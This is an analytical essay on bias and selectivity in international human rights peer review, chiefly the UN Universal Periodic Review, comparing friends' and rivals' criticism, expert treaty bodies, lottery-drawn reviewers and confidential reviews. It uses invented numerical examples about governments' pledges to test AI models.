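Governments spare their friends in peer review, which they would have no reason to do if criticism did no harm. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* finds that reviewers keep to safer subjects with their friends, and they would not need to if the governments under review ignored everything. Those governments also behave as if criticism matters. Some have asked friends to speak, and a friend's mildness is a favour only to a government that would rather not be criticised.

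Keohane and Martin raised an older version of this puzzle when they asked Mearsheimer why governments invest money and reputation in bodies such as NATO if institutions hardly matter. Mearsheimer had speculated that Americans dislike realism because it is pessimistic and clashes with their values, so they favour theories that promise more. Keohane and Martin found it hard to reconcile such a collective delusion with realism's own account of what drives states. The explanation fits the UPR even less well, because American values cannot explain why Tunisia or Iran would want a gentle review.

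Realists have better replies. One is that reviewers criticise rivals to please the public at home. As Keen reports, Terman argues that a government can gain politically by shaming a rival even if the rival takes no notice, because its own public approves and feels superior. Krasner likewise explains hypocrisy by leaders' need to appeal to different constituencies. Criticising a friend wins less approval, and may prompt awkward questions about why the government sells the friend weapons. On this account, reviewers spare their friends because they have no reason to attack them, not because they want to protect them from harm.

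This explains much of the harshness towards rivals, but few voters anywhere have heard of the UPR, and a delegation has very little time to impress them. The explanation also does not account for the choice of subjects. A public that likes to hear its government defend human rights would presumably rather hear it mention torture in a friendly state than schools there.

Another reply is that diplomats go easy on partners out of habit, without working out for each review whether politeness is worthwhile. Staying quiet takes no more effort than speaking, so even a slight reluctance to offend could produce a slight softening, which is roughly what researchers have measured. But politeness alone would soften reviewers' words on every subject, and would not lead them to avoid the subject of torture in particular. Diplomats may have learned which subjects upset which partners, but only from how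 those partners reacted.

The most convincing reply is that criticism can annoy a friend without changing what the friend does. A government may resent an ally's remark about its prisons as a sign of disloyalty and still release nobody, so the reviewer spares its friend to avoid the resentment. Realists who argue this way accept that criticism can harm relations but still hold that it does no good, and the mere fact that governments spare their friends does not refute this position. But a government that resents a remark has given it some weight, and realists still have to explain why that weight should never affect policy, especially when the ally that made the remark supplies the government's weapons.

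### What evidence could settle

Evidence cannot settle whether a true charge deserves less attention because a hypocrite made it, or how much good a review must do to be worth holding. Most of the other questions are factual. Researchers have already shown that reviewers favour their friends, but the argument also depends on rivals accusing governments regardless of their conduct. Comparing what the same rival tells governments with better and worse records would test this. Survey experiments and governments' answers to recommendations can help to show whether governments and their publics discount a rival's criticism. To find out whether a review has any bad consequences for an abusive government, researchers would have to follow its conduct afterwards. To learn whether official praise does harm, they would have to look at what its state media report.

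## The view that political ties give peer review its force

Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten accept most of what the critics say about bias but come to the opposite conclusion. They argue that criticism between governments works through the ties between critic and target, and that if the UPR changes what governments do, politics is the reason. *The Relational Politics of Shame* quotes Sergio Vieira de Mello, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who told the old Commission in 2003 that its members' complaints about politics were "a bit like fish criticizing one another for being wet". Terman extended the argument in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the book that Keen reviewed.

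Other defenders of peer review think it can work in spite of politics. Some expect governments to adopt the standards of the governments they associate with, because they want their approval. Others expect a review to expose governments that break agreements, so that offenders lose aid and trade deals or face protests at home. In both accounts, it matters little who points out the breach. Terman disagrees. In an interview with the University of Chicago about her book, she said that the critic matters at least as much as the criticism.

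### What a friend risks by speaking

Suppose Iran and Britain both tell Saudi Arabia to free a dissident. Iran is a longtime rival with little to lose by embarrassing the Saudis, so its complaint shows only that the two are still rivals. Britain has a profitable relationship to protect, so if it complains, the Saudis can infer that someone in Britain cares a good deal about the dissident, perhaps a minister or voters whose support the minister needs.

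The Saudis also have to consider whether they might lose what they get from Britain. Britain need not threaten anything, because the Saudis can work out that risk for themselves. Giving way to a partner is also easier, because it may not make a ruler look weak at home the way obeying an enemy does.

People therefore believe a friend's criticism, because the friend had something to lose by making it, and the criticism also puts at risk something the target values. These two effects can reach different audiences. A government that tortures prisoners already knows it does, so it learns only about the friend from a rebuke, while foreign observers learn about the prisons. AI pledges might differ, because a government may not know whether a private company skipped a test.

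The risk to the relationship matters most when the critic is the stronger partner. A country that buys its weapons abroad has reason to fear displeasing its supplier, while the supplier can usually find other customers. Terman and Voeten's data fit this argument, since governments more often accepted recommendations from their arms suppliers and from states that voted like them than similar ones from other states.

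### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why observers should believe a friend more than a rival. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government has broken its pledge to test AI models before release. A rival complains 90 per cent of the time if the government broke the pledge, and 80 per cent of the time if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the rival's complaint raises the observer's estimate to:

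0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33

A friend complains 30 per cent of the time if the government broke the pledge, and 2 per cent of the time if it did not. The friend's complaint raises the estimate to:

0.3 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.87

| What the observer hears | How often it happens | Chance that the government broke its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| The rival complains | 83% | 33% |
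| The rival does not complain | 17% | 18% |
| The friend complains | 10% | 87% |
| The friend does not complain | 90% | 23% |

The friend is fifteen times as likely to complain about a broken pledge as about a kept one. For the rival the ratio is only 9 to 8. The result depends heavily on the friend complaining about just 2 per cent of kept pledges. If that figure were 10 per cent, the friend's complaint would raise the estimate only to 56 per cent. A low figure is plausible, since an unfounded accusation would strain the friendship for nothing, but friends can also be misinformed.

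The drawback is that the friend complains in only about one case in ten. Out of 1,000 governments, 300 would break their pledges, and the friend would complain about 90 of them and say nothing about the other 210.

Other governments learn almost nothing from the rival's complaint but a fair amount from its approval. When the rival does not complain, the estimated chance that a government has broken its pledge falls from 30 to 18 per cent, more than when the friend is silent. If American officials reported that a Chinese laboratory had carried out every test it had promised, other governments would have good reason to believe them. That holds only while the rival has a motive to find fault. Suppose a coming summit led the rival to stay silent about 60 per cent of the governments that had broken their pledges and 65 per cent of those that had not. Its silence would then lower the estimate only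 to 28 per cent.

Discounting, which means giving criticism less weight because of who makes it, matters little once someone independent can check the charge. Suppose an outside laboratory can inspect the test records, and that it catches 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly reports one in 1 per cent of cases where there is none. If it reports a breach after the rival has complained, the chance that the breach is real is 98 per cent. If it reports one when the rival has not complained, the chance is still 95 per cent.

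A rival becomes useful when inspectors are available, because it reports 270 of the 300 breaches. But it also accuses 560 innocent governments, so the inspectors would have 830 complaints to check. A rule that complaints must name the model and the release date would help them more than the rival's suspicion. Inspection settles only what observers believe, so a government caught breaking its pledge can still ignore a rival that has nothing it wants.

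### Advisers with known leanings

Political scientists had explained the value of biased advice before the UPR existed. Calvert, in a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker relying on imperfect advice should prefer sources that lean towards the view he already favours, even when other advice is just as easy to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this model to foreign policy. When an adviser recommends against his known bias, as when a general who likes wars advises against one, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not give. A friendly reviewer leans towards approval in the same way, so its disapproval is more informative than a neutral reviewer's.

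*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) makes a related argument about mediators, that a government is more likely to believe a warning from a mediator that favors its side. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that the British would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

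Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning if the British had been bluffing. Russia sided with Serbia, and would have told Milosevic to hold out if it had thought he safely could. (Kydd notes a competing account, in which Russia had already drifted away from Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.)

In Kydd's model, a neutral mediator is no more credible than Haig. A mediator that only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not that is true, because frightened parties make concessions. Similarly, a peer reviewer who had no stake in the matter and wanted a pleasant meeting would have a reason to find that everyone had kept their pledges.

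Kydd and Terman explain credibility differently, however. Kydd's mediator loses nothing by speaking, and the listener believes the mediator because they want similar things. Economists call this cheap talk. People believe a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, because the sender gives something up to send it. Terman's friend sends a costly signal. A friendly government may be credible for both reasons, and in the UPR it would be hard to separate the two.

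A biased source is also believable only to the side it favours. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator cannot build trust between two parties in a single encounter if it is biased towards one of them or interested only in cooperation. It needs to care about the issue and hold a moderate position on it. Washington would have reason to listen if Britain reported that an American company had skipped its tests. But a British assurance that American companies had carried out all their tests would do little to persuade Beijing, which would expect Britain to say so either way.

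Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democracies also gain credibility because their media are more likely to expose deception, which makes deceiving others riskier for those governments. Chinese officials might therefore find Britain somewhat more credible, if they thought British journalists would look for deception.

### Terman's dilemma

If friends are the most effective critics but the least willing, most criticism will come from governments with the least chance of changing anything. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman explains why rivals criticize each other anyway. A government may want to please its own voters or lower its rival's standing. Neither aim requires the rival to change its behavior, and continued violations give the government more to criticize.

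Besides statistics and survey experiments, Terman's book compares two cases involving the same Western onlookers. In 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Saudi Arabia threatened economic retaliation against its critics, and Donald Trump said he would not wreck the economy "by being foolish with Saudi Arabia", according to a University of Chicago podcast with Terman. Rosa Aloisi's review of the book (2024) reports Terman's view that the Saudis released some political dissidents after the American criticism that did come, and would have gone further if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognising the crown prince's immunity. The releases suggest that the criticism had some effect, but nobody can check what further pressure would have achieved.

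The other case concerns Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom an Iranian court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. European governments protested loudly in 2010. Iranian officials, who in Terman's view did not care much about her in particular, accused the West of propaganda, pointed to American executions, and came to defend stoning as part of the country's religious identity. Then Brazil, which was on good terms with Iran, offered her asylum. Iran did not stone her, and Terman believes Brazil's pressure did more than Europe's.

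She may be right, but Brazil spoke up only after the Western protests had begun, and Brazilian activists had pressed their government to act. Without the protests, Brazil might not have made its offer, and the offer may have worked by giving Iran a dignified way out of the trouble the protesters had caused. So rivals' criticism may matter by prompting the target's friends to act.

Terman also claims that criticism from rivals can make abuses worse. She argues that Western governments turned a Ugandan bill against homosexuality into a symbol of independence by condemning it and suspending aid. President Museveni preferred a milder course but could no longer be seen to back down. He signed the bill in 2014, though a court later annulled it on a technicality.

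The UPR itself seems to do less damage. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used the lottery that set the order of reviews to separate the effect of being reviewed from the effect of the conduct that attracts criticism. Reviews led governments to release more political prisoners and prosecute more officials for past abuses, but also to set up fewer truth commissions, which might have uncovered more. Schmidt found no change in governments' general respect for human rights.

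His finding weakens the claim that reviews have no consequences for abusive governments, since these governments free prisoners and try officials they would otherwise have left alone. It does not show whether they were responding to friends, to rivals or to the attention. It also does not contradict Terman on Uganda, where the criticism was far more public than anything said at a UPR session.

Friends could complain more often and still be believed, because their credibility comes from seldom accusing the innocent. If the friend in the example complained about 60 per cent of broken pledges instead of 30, and still made unfounded complaints only 2 per cent of the time, its complaint would raise the estimate to 93 per cent. It holds back because complaining would damage the relationship. Terman's advice that leaders must be willing to put trade or security at risk follows from this.

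### Objections

David Forsythe, another reviewer of the book, thinks its most basic claim "is not new", because scholars have long known that influence varies with the relationship. He gives an example from late 2023, when Iran was denouncing Israel's conduct in Gaza and the United States was quietly urging Israel to take care with civilians. He writes that Israel no doubt discounted what Iran said and gave at least some attention to the United States. The example fits the theory, though "some attention" suggests that even Israel's closest ally had limited influence.

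A more damaging objection is that friends keep to safe issues, as *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* found, so the critics a state is most likely to believe tend not to raise torture. Terman can reply that criticism from an ally who does raise torture is all the more striking, and that progress on safe issues still matters. A woman who gains the right to inherit benefits even if her government's prisons are no better. Both points are sound, but Terman would still have to concede that allies will seldom press each other on the gravest abuses.

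Silence may also do harm. In the example, the 210 governments that broke their pledges and heard nothing from the friend look better after the review than before it, because the friend's silence leads the observer to put the chance that they did so at 23 per cent. Those governments also learn that their friends will tolerate broken pledges. Terman and Voeten think the UPR is mainly useful for revealing which conduct a government can continue without endangering its partnerships, and they allow that Saudi Arabia's allies may embolden it by acquiescing.

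They could answer that friendly states would also keep quiet without a review. A regular review makes their silence more noticeable, which reassures the offender but also gives campaigners in those states something to complain about. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether those campaigners can get a hearing.

Keen pressed a similar point in his exchange with Terman. He has some sympathy for her preference for engaging with adversaries over isolating them, but warns that engagement "can easily shade into complicity", as he thinks it did in Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009. He also cites the famine in Sudan in the late 1980s, when Western governments were reluctant to criticise a tentative ally. Public exposure eventually helped to end the famine and improved aid agencies' access to the south, but Sudan then moved closer to the Middle East and Western governments lost much of their influence.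 Keen concludes that governments need "more frank talking rather than less". The Sudanese case supports Terman's view that criticism from allies is powerful but can damage ties, and it also shows the harm of delaying that criticism.

Keen advises critics to look for values they share with the target, because he thinks criticism works best when such values exist. Terman agrees with the advice but explains it differently in her *Response to David Keen’s Review of The Geopolitics of Pressure* (2025). She points out that people who move to a new culture often change their behaviour to fit in, without believing that the old behaviour was wrong. She thinks an appeal to shared values works because it shows that the critic is not hostile, and hypocrisy spoils criticism because it suggests that the critic wants to do harm.

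A weakness in Terman's explanation is that a rival can talk of shared values as easily as a friend can, so by her own reasoning the target should not believe such talk. Careful language may stop a friend's criticism from sounding like an attack, but it is unlikely to turn a rival into a friend. If Keen is right, quoting a government's own AI pledge back to it should carry some weight whoever does it, because the government has said that it accepts the standard, whereas Terman's view implies that the quotation will help only when the critic seems to wish the government well.

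A relationship may also be worth too little to give criticism any force. Many pairs of governments vote alike at the UN but give each other nothing that either would miss. A critic may also need the target more than the target needs the critic, as the American worry about Saudi oil suggests. The theory therefore applies to fewer friendly relationships than it first seems to.

This view may apply to some rivalries, though, because a government can value its trade with a country it distrusts. The United States and China each sell things the other wants, so an American complaint about a broken AI pledge could frighten Chinese officials even if they thought it insincere. They would probably take it as the start of a trade dispute, and might offer a concession on trade without testing any models.

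### Getting round the dilemma

Terman suggests private diplomacy, which spares the target public humiliation. She admits that leaders get less credit for it. Observers also don't learn of it, so any pressure they might have added is lost. She advises campaigners to press the offender's friends and business partners, as the Brazilian activists did.

Conley Tyler (2026) notes in *The shamer's dilemma* that Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, issued 22 press releases in 2025 condemning human rights violations around the world, while her statements on India were all about trade and security. Conley Tyler thinks some condemnation is worthwhile even when it will not change the target's behavior, because it reaffirms a rule such as the ban on genocide. She also cites a case from Terman's book in which South Africa agreed to sponsor a UN resolution against another African country, on the assumption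 that its sponsorship would count for more than a European country's.

For criticism of friends, Conley Tyler proposes an Australian body, independent of the government, that would report every year on friends and adversaries alike. India might still resent its findings, but ministers could say that they had not written them. By Terman's reasoning, this distance would also weaken the message, because India would not learn whether any Australian minister was willing to risk a trade deal over the findings.

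## The view that better rules can contain selectivity

Conley Tyler's idea of a reporting body outside the government fits a third view, that the procedure causes the bias. In the UPR, any government may say what it likes about any other, in public and under its own name. Supporters of this view think reviewers chosen differently, or bound by other rules, would be fairer.

The UPR's history gives this view some support. The UPR ended the old Commission's practice of picking targets, and a later reform guaranteed every government a turn to speak. But neither change affected what governments say when they speak. Other procedures go further by replacing governments with experts, drawing the reviewers by lot, keeping the findings confidential or limiting the discussion to technical questions.

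### Experts instead of governments

The UN's ten treaty bodies examine the same governments as the UPR, on many of the same subjects. Both processes start from the state's own report and end with recommendations. The main difference is that independent experts, rather than other states, do the judging in the treaty bodies, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of who the reviewers are.

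Carraro made that comparison in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019) by surveying participants online and interviewing forty diplomats and committee members. She asked how far each procedure puts pressure on governments, helps them learn, gives an accurate picture of their conduct and produces recommendations they can carry out.

The expert committees got higher ratings for accuracy than the UPR. Half of the UPR's participants thought it gives an accurate picture to a large extent or completely, and the other half thought it does so only to some extent or not at all. A substantial majority gave the committees one of the top two answers, and nobody chose "not at all". One interviewee suggested removing the names from the UPR reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respects human rights more. The interviewee expected readers to answer wrongly from the UPR reports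 but correctly from the committees' reports. However, Cox found a link between bad records and strong recommendations, which suggests that careful readers of the UPR reports would do better than the interviewee expected.

The UPR did better on pressure. Most participants said that it exerts a lot of peer pressure, and most said that the committees put little or no public pressure on governments. Interviewees attributed the difference to the name of the recommending country, which appears in brackets after every UPR recommendation. One interviewee found it easier to reject a recommendation from an expert than one from Germany or the United States. Another said that governments without much commitment to human rights forget a committee "the moment you leave the room".

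Carraro concluded that experts are more useful to governments that already want to improve, and that the UPR is better at pushing reluctant ones. Her earlier study, *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review* (2017), similarly reported that participants thought politicization did only harm in the expert committees but some good in the UPR. Her doctoral thesis, *A double-edged sword* (2017), adds that they often saw the UPR as unfair to certain groups of states.

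These findings are the opinions of insiders. Carraro defends the method by arguing that nobody can enforce the recommendations, so they work only if participants take them seriously. But people tend to think well of their own work. About 77 per cent of committee members said the committees' recommendations were largely or completely feasible, compared with 53 per cent of diplomats. A similar gap in the answers about accuracy would explain part of the committees' lead.

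Experts can also give conflicting advice. In 2014 the Committee against Torture told Sweden that it should be able to prosecute torture however long ago the crime took place. Three years later the Human Rights Committee recommended a time limit suited to the gravity of the crime. Carraro found that governments use such contradictions to choose the advice they prefer, and sometimes to cast doubt on the committees altogether.

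### Who chooses the experts

Governments nominate and elect the committee members. Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, a blog post about Carraro's research, reports that Britain advertises the posts in major newspapers while other countries choose candidates less openly, and that governments bargain over votes. According to the Geneva Academy's *New Paper Examines the Diversity in Membership of the UN Human Rights*, an average of 44 per cent of treaty body members have worked in the executive branch of their own state. On the Committee on Migrant Workers, more than 80 per cent are government representatives.

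Participants nevertheless consider the committees fairly independent. Carraro (2019), in *Electing the Experts*, calls their independent expertise surprisingly high for bodies whose members are chosen in such political elections. One reason is that the committees decide by consensus, so a member who wants to protect a friendly government has to persuade colleagues from many other countries. In 2018 the chair of the Human Rights Committee, a former Egyptian ambassador, spoke against abortion while the committee was adopting a text on the right to life, and the text partly contradicted him.

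Consensus in the committees filters out some bias, but it also takes the recommending country's name off the recommendation. That name makes a UPR recommendation hard to refuse, and without it a recommendation loses much of its political weight.

foraus' *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, a post by a Swiss foreign-policy think tank, proposes giving civil society groups and national human rights institutions a part in the elections. It also suggests that outside bodies, perhaps at public universities, should monitor the experts' independence. These changes might keep some government loyalists off the committees, but they would not touch the committees' dependence on the UN for money.

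*When the targets are members and donors* suggests that this dependence matters. The United States has been the UN's largest funder, and the study tests whether the Committee against Torture goes easier on countries close to Washington. The committee's reports list positive points and concerns in separate sections, so a computer program could count both in reports published from 2002 to 2017. Countries that voted with the United States more often in the General Assembly received more positive points for each concern. Voting with China or Russia made no difference.

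The estimated gap between countries that hardly ever vote with the United States and those that vote with it about four-fifths of the time is about 35 concerns for every positive point, which seems too large to take literally. A separate model that counts only the concerns gives a more believable drop of almost four concerns as a country votes with the United States more often.

The study also found in several models that more repressive countries received more favourable reports, which should worry those who trust experts. Limited information may be part of the reason, since repressive governments keep journalists out, and countries whose human rights attracted more Western media coverage received more critical reports. The study's method may also be at fault, because it counts a paragraph on systematic torture the same as one on police training, so a short report on a brutal government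 can look mild.

The study's example is also odd. The committee criticised Ukraine little in 2014 despite severe repression, but criticised Japan extensively. The study attributes the difference to Japan voting against the United States more often, yet Japan is one of Washington's closest allies, with a formal security treaty.

A second study, *Contextualizing Donors' Interests*, found a lean in the opposite direction, with the committee on economic, social and cultural rights directing more criticism at countries that have a trade agreement with the United States. The study attributes this to the committee following American interests in each area of policy. Better pay and conditions abroad, for example, would raise the price of a trade partner's exports. That is possible, but the explanation is hard to disprove because it can cover both leniency and harshness towards America's partners.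 The two studies give good reason to doubt that experts are neutral, but weaker reason to think that Washington's money is the cause.

### Reviewers drawn by lot

Another way to contain selectivity is to keep governments as reviewers but stop them from choosing whom to review, as the UN Convention against Corruption does. According to UNODC, the UN office on drugs and crime, two other governments, chosen by lots drawn at the start of each year, review each member. One must come from the same regional group as the state under review. The state first fills in a standard checklist about its own laws, and the reviewers then examine its answers. UNODC uses the same kind of draw for the convention against organised crime, whose members began their reviews in three groups between 2020 and 2022, as its *Drawing of lots* explains.

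Choosing reviewers by lottery stops a government from packing its review with friends and stops its rivals from volunteering in order to criticize it, but it does not make the chosen reviewers any fairer. One country may draw two friends and the next two rivals, so the lottery spreads bias randomly among countries without removing it from individual reviews.

The rules also let some of the choice back in. Under the procedure that the United Nations (2010) set out for the first draw, a state under review may ask for the draw to be repeated up to twice. Suppose a fifth of the eligible countries are ones that the government would rather avoid. For either of its reviewers, a single draw gives it one of those countries 20 per cent of the time. If it can reject the result twice, it ends up with one only when all three draws go badly:

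0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

A government may have innocent reasons for wanting a redraw, such as a reviewer that works in another language. But a government that wanted to avoid rivals could nearly always avoid them.

The regional rule has a similar drawback. The reviewer from the same region should, if possible, have a similar legal system, which helps it understand what it reads. But neighbours are often friends, which may explain the regional protection that Cox found in the UPR. Elsewhere the rule could have the opposite effect, since India and Pakistan belong to the same regional group, as do China and Japan.

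### Keeping the findings confidential

The UN publishes summaries of the corruption reviews, but the full reports are confidential unless the state under review publishes them. Confidentiality is meant to make both sides franker. When the full report is private, reviewers have less reason to attack a rival for show, and governments have less reason to deny their failings.

Closing a review to onlookers also has drawbacks. Terman and Byun argue that reviewers criticise their friends to earn credit with onlookers. Without onlookers, a reviewer may treat its rivals more politely and criticise its friends even less. In *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed*, which compares the UPR with the corruption review, Carraro and Jongen point out that a peer review can have effects only if participants accept its authority. Openness is supposed to create that acceptance, but several scholars think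 it can also do damage.

Anti-corruption campaigners mostly want more openness. The UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups, objects that each government decides how public its own review will be. Its *UNCAC Review Mechanism* says governments may also decide whether to involve civil society at all. The Coalition's *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* recommends learning from the UPR, and its *Keeping Up with the Times* argues that secrecy and the lack of clear follow-up make the reviews less effective.

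The reviews have also fallen behind. The resolution that created them, published by UNODC, planned two five-year cycles starting in 2010. The Coalition's *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)* reports that governments have until the end of 2027 to finish both. Even without help from friendly states, governments can escape a lot of scrutiny through delay.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from finding out whether it works. Researchers could compare the recommendations that friends and rivals made in the UPR, but they can't do the same with confidential reports. People who believe that closed reviews are fairer therefore have to rely mainly on what participants tell them.

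A rule change in figure skating shows how secrecy can affect biased judging. After a scandal over traded votes at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that judges who made deals could not check whether their partners had kept them. The economist Eric Zitzewitz compared results before and after the change and found that the advantage a skater gained from having a judge of the same nationality on the panel grew by about a fifth. Hiding the names had also stopped journalists and fans from catching biased judges. The union resumed publishing the names in 2016.

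Skating is very different from diplomacy, and the corruption review hides its findings but not its reviewers' identities. The comparison is closer for proposals to let governments criticise each other anonymously. Anonymity would protect a government that criticised a friend, but also one that made a false charge against a rival.

### Written questions between specialists

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, relies on its subject matter to keep politics out. Every three years each member reports on the safety of its civilian nuclear power plants. The other members send written questions about the report, and the government answers them in writing before a meeting. Many attendees work for nuclear regulators, and the debates are confidential.

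When a reviewer asks about backup power for a reactor's cooling pumps, other engineers can assess the answer, no matter who asked. A government can use such a question to embarrass a rival, but the rival can defend itself with a good answer, which is harder to do when the charge is general. Reviewers also have their own reasons to want the truth, because fallout crosses borders and an accident in one country turns voters against nuclear power in others. A regulator who ignores an ally's dangerous reactor may therefore suffer for it.

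Even so, a polite technical review can miss a great deal. Japan had been through four rounds of review by 2008, and three years later a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was inadequately protected against one. This does not prove that friends went easy on Japan, because specialists from any country might have overlooked the danger if they relied on Japan's own reports. After the accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to strengthen safety requirements, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

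Specialists are sometimes harsh with countries friendly to their own. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery reviews how well its members punish companies that bribe foreign officials. *No Shame While Naming and Shaming* draws on more than 40 interviews with participants and a computer analysis of the tone of the group's reports and press releases. It found that the group had become harsh with its members, though it describes the reach of such shaming as limited.

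One likely reason is that German companies lose contracts if France lets its companies pay bribes, so Germany has a motive to criticise France however friendly the two are. In Krasner's terms, an agreement against bribery is a contract and not a convention. The group's frankness may owe less to its specialists than to the interests of the governments that send them.

### Officials lean too

Professional staff might seem safer than governments or elected experts, because they collect facts for a living and follow standard methods. The US State Department has published yearly reports on human rights in other countries since the 1970s, and Amnesty International, an independent campaigning organisation, has covered many of the same countries. Nancy Qian and David Yanagizawa (2009) measured American bias by the difference between the two sets of reports. They identified America's Cold War allies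 by their votes in the General Assembly, then compared the difference for allies and for other countries before and after the Cold War ended.

A strength of their design is that it compares reports from during and after the Cold War. They found that being an American ally improved a country's State Department report, relative to Amnesty's, only while the Cold War lasted. If the State Department simply knew more than Amnesty about friendly countries, the gap should have survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Any bias in Amnesty's reports would affect the result only if it had also changed for allies when the Cold War ended.

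*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) found the same preference in the State Department's internal cables. Freedom House, an American organisation, rated Latin American and Middle Eastern governments as about equally repressive at the time. Yet 5.96 per cent of cables for ten South American countries mentioned human rights, compared with 0.85 per cent for nine countries in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia, Iran and Israel. Whether a country was a Cold War ally was the factor most strongly associated with whether diplomats showed any interest in human rights.

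Diplomats wrote these cables for colleagues, so a wish to impress the public cannot explain the silence. They may have been writing what Washington asked for, since members of Congress were paying close attention to Chile and Argentina. In that case the reporting would still have been selective, but the selectivity would have come from Washington rather than the embassy.

Staff can also lose the protection of professional habits. In its August 2025 edition, the State Department wrote that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" in El Salvador, whose government had agreed that year to imprison people deported from the United States. The previous edition had listed torture and life-threatening prison conditions. One country's chapter can't show how biased the whole series is, but such a large change in one year is hard to explain by events in El Salvador's prisons.

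International staff also seem to favour countries close to Washington, even though they do not answer to a single government. Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland (2008) studied forecasts made by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts as elections approached, which would have suited governments seeking re-election. *When the targets are members and donors* reviews research that found the IMF also attached fewer conditions to its loans to such countries.

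An inflation forecast is easier to check than a judgment about human rights, because anyone can compare it with the actual figure a year later. Rules that produce checkable statements may therefore limit bias more reliably than rules about who makes the statements. Whether an AI laboratory tested a model before release is a question of fact, but outsiders can check it only if the laboratory kept records and shows them.

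### Strong or even-handed

Terman and Byun's work on safe and sensitive issues suggests one reason why changing the rules does not solve the problem of selectivity. The more a rebuke hurts a government, the more the reviewer cares whether that government is a friend or a rival, so reviewers will be most selective about the most forceful criticism. If that is right, states cannot enforce a rule both strongly and even-handedly.

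A small formula shows how this works. Suppose that a reviewer's gain from criticising another government is:

gain = credit + hurt × attitude

In this example, which uses invented numbers, credit is what the reviewer earns from onlookers and equals 2. Attitude is +1 towards a rival, whom the reviewer likes to hurt, −1 towards a friend and 0 if the reviewer is neutral.

| Subject | How much criticism hurts | Gain from criticising a rival | Gain from criticising a friend | Gain for a neutral judge |
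|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Torture | 3 | 5 | −1 | 2 |

The reviewer will raise schools with any state, but torture only with a rival, which matches what Terman and Byun found. The gain from criticizing a rival exceeds the gain from criticizing an ally by twice the hurt the criticism causes, so the two are equal only when criticism does not hurt. A neutral judge has the same reason to raise torture with every state.

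The formula also shows that states might escape the trade-off when the reviewer itself is harmed by others breaking the rule, because that harm adds to its gain from criticising them. For example, German companies losing contracts to French bribes might add 3 to every gain for the German government. Criticising a friend on a painful subject would then be worth 2 instead of −1. The bribery group's harsh tone suggests that this happens. Torture in a friend's prisons does not harm the reviewer, so the trade-off may be worst in human rights.

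### When states are not the judges

The trade-off in using a neutral judge depends on why criticism hurts. If Terman is right that it hurts mainly because it puts a valuable relationship at risk, a neutral judge's criticism will hurt less, because the judge has no arms sales or trade to withdraw. Carraro's interviews fit this, since participants thought the experts were more accurate but easier to forget. If governments punish a state over the experts' findings, they can still choose which findings to act on, so the selectivity returns.

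The force can come from someone other than a foreign government, however. One of Carraro's interviewees credited the Committee against Torture with helping to bring down Jon Burge, a former Chicago police commander accused of torturing suspects. The committee raised the matter when it examined the United States in 2006, and in 2010 a court convicted Burge of lying about the torture, because the time limit for charging him with torture itself had passed. Local lawyers and journalists had pursued Burge for years, so the committee deserves only part of the credit. But an American court imposed the punishment, and it had no reason to care whether the committee's members liked the United States.

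This works only where courts are independent and campaigners can speak freely. Elsewhere, nobody inside the country can force a government to improve, and Carraro found that the committees can do nothing when a government does not want to. Her interviewees mentioned that Angola adopted a law against domestic violence shortly after a committee recommended one, but they did not say that anyone had forced the government to do so.

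States could also give an outside judge real power. The World Trade Organization did so with its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. It ruled against the United States and the European Union as well as smaller members, and a government that won could impose tariffs on one that would not comply. The United States came to object to its rulings and blocked the appointment of new judges, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few to hear appeals. Even before that, large economies could retaliate more effectively than small ones.

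So the trade-off is not strict when states are not the judges, because a court can be both stronger and fairer than a group of diplomats. But states decide whether to create and keep such courts. Carraro writes that most states are reluctant to accept coercive oversight, and that the UN's human rights reviews arguably exist only because they are not binding.

### The defence of gentle review

If governments will not accept a strong judge, one response is to stop seeking one. *More Honey Than Vinegar* (2014) presents peer review as a middle ground between enforcing universal human rights from outside and leaving each country to govern itself. It argues that the human rights movement has matured by learning to work through ordinary diplomacy as well as law. In this view, gentle review should come first, with harsher legal measures available when it fails.

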